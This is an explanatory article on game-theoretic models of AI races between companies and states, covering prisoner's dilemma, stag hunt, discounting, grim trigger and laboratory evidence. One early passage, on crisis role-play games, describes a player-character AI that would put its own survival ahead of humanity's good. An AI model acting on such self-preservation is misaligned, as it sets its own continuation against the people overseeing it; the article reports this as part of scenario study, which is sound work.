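# Cooperation and defection between AI developers and states in games with negotiation between turns

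## How a game of AI competition is set up

Companies in the United States, China and a few other countries are trying to build AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Governments fund these companies, regulate them, and want to use the systems in their own economies and armies. Whoever builds such a system first may gain a large advantage, and everyone may suffer if someone builds one carelessly. How fast each of them should move therefore depends on how fast it expects the others to move. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others do, and strategists have applied it to arms races since the early Cold War.

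AI companies and governments make decisions repeatedly and talk in between. Companies release a model, watch their competitors and decide what to do next. Governments meet, sign or reject an agreement, and meet again the next year. The natural model is a game of many turns, with negotiation between turns. A player cooperates by keeping to the slower or safer course that the players would jointly prefer, and defects by taking the faster or less safe course for private gain, openly or in secret.

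### Players, aims and moves

The simplest models have two players. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The model leaves out companies because it treats them as following national policy. Role-play exercises include companies as well as countries. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an eight-player game with a president and a defence chief for each of the United States and China, and a chief executive and a head of AI research for each of Alphabet and Tencent. The game's successor, Intelligence Rising, usually has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

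Some exercises add a player for the AI system itself. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler recounts playing this role while others played a US president and a chief of staff. Dice determined his character's values. The AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose.

The players' goals partly conflict and partly overlap. In a five-team simulation that Contrary Research wrote for a retreat, the leading AI company has to stay at the frontier, ship products, and avoid both nationalisation and building something it can't control. The Chinese team has to close the gap in computing power. The safety-focused company has to show that safe AI can win commercially before its money runs out. Each team also has a hidden objective that the others learn only at the end, so a move that looks foolish to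 them may be sensible.

Formal models reduce all this to numbers called payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every economically relevant field. A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a rival who builds it safely is worth 1 − W, where W runs from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer a harm C, which may be larger than 1.

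Players in the exercises that Avin and colleagues ran launched research projects, lobbied, taxed or broke up technology companies, poached each other's researchers, spied, and interfered with each other's hardware. A formal model reduces these moves to two options, holding back or racing. Roussel and colleagues note that a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety, would be realistic and might change the results.

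### One turn, played through

Contrary Research's game has six rounds, each representing about six months, with two minutes each for open talks, private talks and writing orders. Avin and colleagues used four to eight turns, each representing a year or two. Both games follow a similar sequence, which resembles that of the board game Diplomacy. Players talk, commit to actions simultaneously, and then learn what happened. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which had language models play leaders in a nuclear crisis, adopted simultaneous moves because real leaders have to anticipate a rival's move rather than wait to react to it.

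In this invented example, the players are two companies, Arbor and Beacon, and the government of the country where both have their headquarters. Each turn lasts six months.

In the open talks, the government proposes a cap on the computing power each company may use to train a new model this turn, and both companies accept. Arbor then suggests that the companies exchange the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and Beacon agrees.

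In the private talks that follow, the government threatens to revoke the permit for Beacon's new data centre if Beacon breaks the cap. Beacon promises to comply. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk because Beacon gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it.

Then everyone writes orders in secret. Arbor trains a model below the cap and sends the test results to Beacon. Beacon sends its results too, but also starts a training run at twice the cap on computers a subsidiary rents abroad. The government hires inspectors and drafts a revocation order but doesn't sign it.

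When the orders take effect, both sets of test results arrive. That deal was self-enforcing. It has held without policing because each company learned something useful from the other's results and gave up little by sending its own. The cap has failed, but only Beacon knows, because the inspectors visited its sites at home and found nothing wrong.

By the next talks, Beacon is selling a product that seems too good to have come from a capped training run. Arbor asks about it, and Beacon says it found a better algorithm. The government is now suspicious, half a year after the breach. This delay is called the detection lag. The government has a revocation order ready to sign, but shutting the data centre would also deprive it of computing power it wants for its rivalry with foreign states, and Beacon knows this. Beacon offers to return to the cap if the government drops the matter. Such talks,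 in which players may agree after a breach to waive the punishment they had threatened, are called renegotiation.

### Four two-player games

Whether Arbor and Beacon could have kept the cap without a government depends on how each company ranks the four possible outcomes. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a player receives the reward R if both cooperate, the punishment P if both defect, the temptation T if it alone defects, and the sucker's payoff S if it alone cooperates. How the players rank these payoffs determines which game they are in. The tables below give Arbor's payoff first and Beacon's second. The numbers only rank the outcomes, from 3 for the best to 0 for the worst.

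In the prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Beacon holds back | Beacon races |
|---|---|---|
| **Arbor holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Arbor races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied this structure at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other. Racing is a dominant move because it gives Arbor a higher payoff whatever Beacon does. If Beacon holds back, Arbor gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If Beacon races, Arbor gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for Beacon, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both held back.

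The stag hunt differs only in that mutual restraint is better than being the only one to race, so R > T > P > S.

| Stag hunt | Beacon holds back | Beacon races |
|---|---|---|
| **Arbor holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Arbor races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes the story that gives the stag hunt its name. Hunters surround a stag and will all eat well if each keeps his place, but a hunter who suspects that another will run after a rabbit does better to chase one himself. A hunter who trusts the others is not tempted to exploit them, so cooperation breaks down when the hunters doubt one another.

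Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight for each other. The worst outcome is that neither swerves, and the payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P.

| Chicken | Beacon holds back | Beacon races |
|---|---|---|
| **Arbor holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Arbor races** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player wants to race if the other will yield and to yield if the other will race, which rewards looking reckless.

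In deadlock the order is T > P > R > S, so both players prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint.

| Deadlock | Beacon holds back | Beacon races |
|---|---|---|
| **Arbor holds back** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Arbor races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Players gain nothing from a deal to hold back if they would all rather race. Oye's example is a Soviet Union and a United States that both prefer an arms race to arms control.

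One technology can produce more than one of these games. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose that building them costs 1 and lets a country take 2 from an unarmed rival. Building is then a prisoner's dilemma. Using them against a rival who can hit back is closer to a stag hunt, since each side would rather refrain if it were sure the other would too. In AI, *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, classes races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue instead that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, because losing control or starting a great-power war would ruin the winner too.

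A single turn, which game theorists call the stage game, can also be a different kind of game from the whole. In the laboratory race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs in each round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which make it a deadlock. But a company that develops unsafely also builds up a risk of losing everything when the race ends. Two companies that always play safe expect 59 points each, from half of a 100-point prize plus nine rounds at 1 point. Two that always play unsafe expect 68 each if the risk is ignored. Once each company's chance of losing everything passes about 13 per cent, that expected score falls below 59, and the race as a whole is a dilemma even though each round is still a deadlock.

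### Equilibrium, credible threats and the weight of the future

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. A cell in the tables is an equilibrium if neither company would rather switch. In the prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is the mutual race, even though both companies would prefer mutual restraint. The stag hunt has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Chicken has two equilibria in which one company races and the other yields, and a third in which both choose at random. In deadlock the only equilibrium is again the mutual race, but both companies prefer it to mutual restraint.

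When a game has several moves in sequence, a strategy is a plan for every situation that could arise. Some equilibria then depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Take the government's threat against Beacon, and suppose for simplicity that the government always detects a breach.

| What happens | Beacon's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon obeys the cap | 2 | 3 |
| Beacon breaks it and the government revokes the permit | 0 | 0 |
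| Beacon breaks it and the government lets it pass | 3 | 1 |

It is an equilibrium for Beacon to obey the cap and for the government to plan to revoke the permit after any breach. Beacon's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it broke the cap, and the government gains nothing by changing its plan because it never has to act on it. But if Beacon did break the cap, the government would get 1 by letting the breach pass and 0 by revoking the permit, so this equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories the plan was meant to prevent. In the only subgame-perfect outcome of this game, Beacon breaks the cap and the government does not revoke the permit.

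The threat would become credible if revoking the permit benefited the government later, for example because Arbor is watching and will draw conclusions from it. How much a later benefit counts depends on the discount factor, usually written δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next turn relative to this one. A payoff of 2 in every turn forever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ), which is 20 if δ is 0.9 and 4 if δ is 0.5.

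Impatience lowers δ, and so does the chance that the game will end before the next turn. A chief executive who values next year's returns at 95 per cent of this year's, and sees an 80 per cent chance that the contest will still be open, has a δ of 0.76. In the repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues use only the probability p that nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can stand in for people at most tasks) in a given round. The returns that countries earn along the way then count p/(1 − p) times in the total, which is nine times if p is 0.9 and once if p is 0.5, so players who expect the game to end soon have little to lose in later rounds.

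### Three kinds of evidence

Formal models prove results about hypothetical players. Their strength is that anyone can check which assumption produces which conclusion, so a model can refute a claim such as "racing is always the rational choice" by showing conditions under which it isn't. It cannot establish whether those conditions hold in reality. Roussel and colleagues set the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys of researchers that they note are quite uncertain. They also treat each state as a single decision-maker, which they list as a limitation because an American administration facing an election has short-term incentives that may differ from the national interest. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks and benefits, so negotiation can do little except settle which equilibrium they play.

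In a played game, people or language models take the players' roles. Role-play is good for finding moves and sequences that no modeller wrote down. Some evidence suggests that it also forecasts well. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which groups acting out the parties to a conflict predicted the real decisions far better than experts who only tried to imagine the other side's position. But in an AI role-play, a facilitator decides what follows from each action, so the result depends heavily on what the facilitator believes about AI. Many players also had little idea what the head of an AI laboratory cares about. A role-play in which everyone cooperates shows that cooperation could happen, but not how likely it is.

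Laboratory games are less realistic but give researchers more control. Researchers fix the payoffs, change one condition at a time and count what people do, which lets them identify causes. However, the players compete for points, and none of them leads a company or an army. Language models cost less than human subjects but are weak substitutes for them. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the laboratory race described above and followed more extreme policies than human players did.

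Real bargaining involves the real players and stakes, but it happens only once, much of it is secret, and observers can't see the payoffs. Oye passes on a warning about inferring motives from outcomes. An observer who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a deal, and one who sees cooperation should suspect harmony, a situation in which nobody had anything to gain by defecting. The warning applies to the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which twenty-eight countries voiced concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues count it among the signs that governments fear a loss of control more than they used to. They may be right, but the declaration didn't oblige anyone to slow down, and a government in any of the four games above could have signed it.

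## Why a player gains by cutting safety in a single round

Safety work uses money, staff and time that a developer could spend on getting ahead. A developer that skips this work keeps everything it saves, while much of the added danger falls on other people. Several formal models measure how strong this temptation is. They differ mainly in how often the players choose and in who suffers when something goes wrong.

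### One choice of safety level

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

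A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, all the teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, since the two outcomes differ by e, but only if the system works. The gain is therefore εse/µ. The loss is ε/n, the extra chance of disaster times the team's chance of winning. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(en), unless µ is at least en, in which case the teams choose complete safety.

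With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so a team less often bears the consequences of its own carelessness, but it still gains as much by cutting safety.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table shows this chance for a µ of 1.5, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

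| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. A team that knows only its own skill takes risks if that skill is low. When all skills are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the second team could overtake it by dropping its own precautions.

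Adding teams can lower the danger if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the unskilled teams that take risks are then less likely to win. With a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was realistic in 2013, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now sell their AI models to the public, so rivals can test them, although a company's best internal model may be better than the one it sells. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that keeping capabilities secret would make agreements harder to reach. Later game-theoretic models give mixed results on whether knowing a rival's position raises the risk.

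### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

A firm may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even when it expects that reaching AGI will leave the winner worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases both the total speed and the chance that AGI brings catastrophe when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, yet they still race.

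Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes one, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. In an invented example, success is worth 10 to the winner, every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, while losing to a rival is worth −8. Every firm would prefer that nobody built the system, but each would rather build it than let another firm do so.

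This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep investing in it. They may want a rule that slows everyone but have no reason to slow down alone. In this model, a firm that could credibly commit to caution would lead its rivals to slow down too, because they would have less to keep up with. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player races whatever the other does.

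The model also implies that limiting computing power could raise the chance of catastrophe when there are few firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but in this case the firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the chance of catastrophe.

### Safety as a cost in every round

In both of these models each competitor makes its decision once and for all, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divide the race into rounds, with a market to share in each round and a large prize at the end. Two developers choose in every round between safe and unsafe development. The market is worth b per round, and the developers share it in proportion to their speed. Safe development has a speed of 1 and costs c. Unsafe development costs nothing extra and has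 a speed of s, which is greater than 1. (The letter s stands for speed here, not for safety.)

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives the payoff matrix in its simplest form. The entries below are the row developer's payoffs when b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
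| **Safe** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

Two safe developers split a market worth 4 and each pay 1 for safety, which leaves each with 1. If only one is unsafe, it does 1.5 of every 2.5 units of work and gets 2.4 of the market. The safe one gets the remaining 1.6 and pays 1 for safety, which leaves it with 0.6. If both are unsafe, they split the market and pay nothing for safety, so each gets 2.

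Switching from safe to unsafe therefore gains 1.4 whatever the rival does. The saved cost of safety accounts for 1 of this, and market share accounts for the other 0.4, which is either taken from a safe rival or kept from an unsafe one. Unsafe development is dominant for any positive c and any s above 1. Each round is also a deadlock, since the market is no larger when products are safe. The laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses the same matrix.

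The 2019 version adds a chance that customers find out about unsafe development and refuse the product, in which case the developer earns nothing that round. With the numbers above, safe development becomes the better choice against any rival once the chance of detection exceeds about 58 per cent. Above that level, an unsafe developer facing a safe one expects to earn less than the 1 it would get by also being safe.

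### Short and long races

Apart from detection, the only risk to a developer from unsafe development is a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. A developer that is unsafe in half the rounds is half as likely to face a disaster as one that is unsafe in every round. Whether this risk is enough to deter unsafe development depends on the length of the race.

Han and colleagues set the final prize at 10,000 points. Over a race of 100 rounds, that is 100 points per round, far more than a developer earns from the market. Over a million rounds, it is only 0.01 points per round, so nearly all of the payoff comes from the market. An unsafe developer also finishes in two-thirds of the time a safe one takes, so the prize adds more to its average payoff per round. The table gives average payoffs per round when the chance of disaster from constant unsafe development is 60 per cent and nobody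 detects the unsafe development.

| | 100 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Both safe** | 51 | 1.01 |
| **Unsafe against safe** | 61 | 0.97 |
| **Both unsafe** | 31 | 0.80 |
| **Safe against unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The short race is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that is unsafe against a safe rival wins the whole prize, and wins it sooner, which raises the prize's value from 100 to 150 per round. It has a 40 per cent chance of keeping the prize, so its expected payoff is 60 per round, compared with the certain 50 it would get by staying safe and splitting the prize. In the long race, the same danger produces a stag hunt, because there is hardly any prize to win and the unsafe developer risks a long stream of earnings for a slightly larger share of the market.

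The type of game depends on the chance of disaster. In the short race with s = 1.5, two developers do better if both are unsafe as long as that chance is below about 33 per cent, which makes the race a deadlock. From there to about 67 per cent it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above that it is a stag hunt until disaster is almost certain. Han and colleagues model a population of developers who copy whoever is doing well. Unsafe development spreads in that population if the chance of disaster is below 78 per cent, which is some way into the stag hunt, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets almost nothing. They call the range from 33 to 78 per cent the dilemma zone, where developers would all do better if they were safe but tend to become unsafe. The zone extends further with more than two teams, since one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the others.

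Han and colleagues found in 2020 that starting safe and then copying the rival's last move doesn't help as a defence in a short race. The unsafe developer gets ahead in the first round, the copier then matches its speed, and the gap never closes. Copying does well in a long race, where the prize matters less than the many rounds in which the copier can answer an unsafe move.

These results assume that every developer competes equally with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates networks in which a few developers have many rivals and most have few. Unsafe development was much less common in these networks than under that assumption, in both short and long races. Placing developers on a grid, where each has the same number of neighbours, hardly changed the results.

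Han and colleagues conclude that if disaster is unlikely enough, regulators should leave unsafe development alone and, in some long races, even encourage it. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. A regulator who also counted harm to the public would want safety at lower levels of risk than their thresholds suggest.

### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

In the models so far, players cannot wait for the technology to become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds this option. Two states are learning to use a dangerous military technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in each period has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy the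 technology without risk. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, the enmity between them, which is less than 1.

In one example from Stafford and colleagues, the enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. The table follows the least dangerous equilibrium, as they do, and its last column is calculated from the example's settings.

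| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. | about 4% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version. | about 10% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once. | about 17% |

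Engineers who cut the danger of the most powerful version from 22 to 16 per cent would more than quadruple the danger of the race. Each deployment is safer, but states that had been too frightened to deploy now do so, and each has to take into account that the other may do the same. Cutting the danger below 16 per cent does make the race safer, because both states are already as reckless as they can be. With higher enmity, the states tolerate more danger before they hold back, so the perverse effect begins at a higher level of risk.

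Safety research raises the overall risk only if the technology was dangerous enough to make its owners cautious and the improvement is too small to offset the extra risks they then take. A safety advance therefore helps most when an agreement stops the players from using it to go faster.

Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a leader whose small lead is public takes great risks. When states can wait, the more dangerous player may be a laggard that hates the prospect of losing and has technology good enough to gamble with. If that laggard catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful that it understands better, so the risk falls. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. They illustrate enmity by suggesting that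 Britain would hardly cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might.

### Which game the United States and China are playing

People usually describe the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, and Abraham and colleagues use the term in the title of their RAND report. Others think the race is worth winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". On this view, the United States must not let a rival build it first. President Trump has said that "America is going to win it", according to *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay that opposes the policy.

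Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premise and argue that it leads to the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities jumped too quickly for rivals to keep up, and people are most likely to lose control during such a jump. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home. So each state should prefer mutual restraint to winning, which makes the contest a stag hunt.

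Katzke and Futerman give an example in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. They conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But this conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. If that payoff were only 3, a state would do better to hold back only if it thought the chance was above one half.

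A small calculation shows where the camps part. It uses the payoffs of Roussel and colleagues, in which a safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, and a disaster costs both states C. Suppose also that restraint is safe and gives each state an even chance of being first, that a state racing alone always wins, and that any race has a chance d of ending in disaster. Mutual restraint is then worth 1 − W/2, and racing alone is worth (1 − d) − dC. Racing alone is better if

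d < W / (2(1 + C)).

The contest is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below a certain threshold, and a stag hunt if it is above. A state will accept more danger when the winner's advantage, W, is larger. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), the threshold is 25 per cent. If a disaster is three times as bad (C = 3), the threshold is 12.5 per cent. Two analysts who both put the chance of disaster at 15 per cent, the figure Roussel and colleagues use, can therefore disagree about which game it is because one of them thinks a disaster would be worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has sliders that let readers try their own estimates.

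A state that thinks the race is worth winning will prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint only if it also believes it will probably win. Suppose again that W = 1 and C = 1, and that a state expects to win a mutual race nine times in ten but would lose that lead by holding back. It prefers the mutual race whenever d is below about 21 per cent, so for that state the game is a deadlock. Its rival, which expects to win one time in ten, would much rather have a deal. The two governments can therefore be in different games, and the one in front has less reason to negotiate.

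Katzke and Futerman's best point is that W and d are not independent. The sudden leap that would make the prize decisive would also make the system hard to control, so someone who assumes a very large W should not also assume a very small d. This doesn't prove that the threshold has been passed, since a government may trust its own engineers more than Katzke and Futerman do, or may want dominance as well as survival. And if a disaster would strike both states whoever caused it, each still wants to race if it expects the other to. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system if it races, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. An agreement that brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, even if American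 engineers had made no progress on control.

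## How the prospect of retaliation sustains restraint, and when it stops working

No court can make the United States and China keep an agreement to slow down, and rival companies often have no outside enforcer either. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. But Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Without an enforcer, the players have to enforce the agreement themselves, which they can do because they meet again every turn and each can respond to a breach by racing later.

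### The grim-trigger condition

Suppose Arbor and Beacon both follow grim trigger, which means holding back until anyone races and then racing for ever. A company that keeps holding back gets the reward R every turn, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it races now, it gets the temptation T this turn and the punishment P in every later turn, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

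Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose a company gets T = 5 in the round it breaches the deal, R = 3 in each round both hold back, and P = 1 in each round both race. The discount factor δ must then be at least 0.5 for the deal to hold. If δ is 0.9, holding back is worth 30 and a breach is worth 5 + 9 = 14, so the deal holds easily. If δ is 0.4, holding back is worth 5 and a breach about 5.7, so each company cheats. The threat to race for ever after a breach is credible because, once one company does so, the other can do no better than race as well.

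In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh apply grim trigger to two AI firms. The firms can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress immediately, so a firm that speeds up gains almost nothing before its rival responds. The threat of a permanent race then sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing forever to racing forever. This holds only if the risk of disaster is limited, because a firm would not carry out a threat to race if racing were too dangerous.

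### The folk theorem

Retaliation can sustain other outcomes besides mutual restraint. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved that in an infinitely repeated two-player game, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than the lowest payoff its rival could force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that lowest payoff is P, since a company can always race. With three or more players, the theorem also needs a condition that lets the players reward whoever carries out a punishment.

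The theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones, so patience makes a fair deal possible without making it likely. Suppose S, the payoff from holding back alone, is 0, and δ is 0.9. Beacon could race every second turn while Arbor never does, with each threatening to race permanently if the other departs from this pattern. Beacon would average about 4 per turn. Arbor would average about 1.5, half of what mutual restraint offers, but it would still comply because a permanent race would give it only 1. Racing in every turn is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

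### The last turn

Retaliation requires a later turn. If Arbor and Beacon both know that the game ends after turn ten, neither can be punished for racing in turn ten, so both race. Because both know in turn nine that this will happen, neither can threaten to race in turn ten as a punishment or promise to hold back as a reward. Both therefore race in turn nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. A treaty with a fixed expiry date and no prospect of renewal could fail this way, and so could an agreement among developers who all expected superintelligence in the same month.

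An uncertain ending avoids the problem. If every turn has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, the players never know that they are on the last turn.

Unravelling also depends on the players being sure of each other's motives. Fudenberg and Maskin describe earlier work showing that a small doubt about those motives can restore cooperation even when the ending is fixed. If Arbor thinks Beacon might honour the deal until someone betrays it, even when cheating would pay, Arbor has reason not to betray it early, and Beacon has reason to protect that reputation. In a stag hunt, the last turn is not a problem, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium of a single turn.

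### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters imitate an endless game by ending it at random. They tell players the chance of another round, which acts as the discount factor. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pools data on prisoner's dilemmas from 15 papers, with 2,415 players and about 157,000 choices. The table gives the paper's estimates of how many players cooperate in the first round, for payoffs that put the grim-trigger threshold at one third.

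| Chance of another round | Player's first game | Player's fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 81% |

The prospect of a long future strongly affects how experienced players behave, but has only a slight effect on beginners. Developers and governments will probably go through a race to superintelligence only once, so the beginners' results in the first column may be the better guide to how they would behave, although they do have experience of trade disputes and arms control.

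Passing the grim-trigger threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In the fifteenth game, 53 per cent of players opened by cooperating when mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 17 per cent when it could not. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that a stricter test predicts behaviour better. It asks whether grim trigger beats constant defection against a rival who is equally likely to follow either, which requires

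δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the stricter test raises the threshold for δ from 0.5 to 0.6. When cooperation was an equilibrium but failed this test, players cooperated about as rarely as they do in a single-round game. Passing the test was not always enough to produce high rates of cooperation, which appeared only when δ was well above the threshold.

Unlike the grim-trigger condition, the stricter condition depends on S, the payoff for holding back alone, because a player who doubts its rival worries about ending up with that payoff. An AI agreement that limited how far a betrayed party could fall behind should therefore help sustain restraint, even if cheating remained as tempting as before.

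Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) found more cooperation in laboratory games that ended at random than in fixed-length games of the same expected length. The survey also cites a public-goods experiment in which contributions were no higher with a random ending, though they fell further by the last round when the length was fixed.

### When one breach can win the race

Grim trigger works only if the victim of a breach can still retaliate. In an AI race, a secret burst of development might give one side a lead that its rival can never close, and retaliation would then come too late to matter.

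In an invented example, the payoffs are again 5, 3 and 1, and δ is 0.9. A breach now has a probability q of winning a decisive lead, worth 50 from the next turn on, which is the same as receiving 5 in every later turn. If the breach doesn't win outright, both sides race for ever, which is worth 10. The breach is therefore worth

5 + 0.9 × (50q + 10(1 − q)) = 14 + 36q.

Restraint is still worth 30, so it fails once the probability q exceeds 16/36, or about 0.44. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the prize.

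| Value of a decisive lead | Restraint fails if the chance of winning outright exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20 | never fails |
| 30 | 89% |
| 50 | 44% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 200 | 9% |

If a decisive lead pays T in every later turn, the grim-trigger condition becomes

δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

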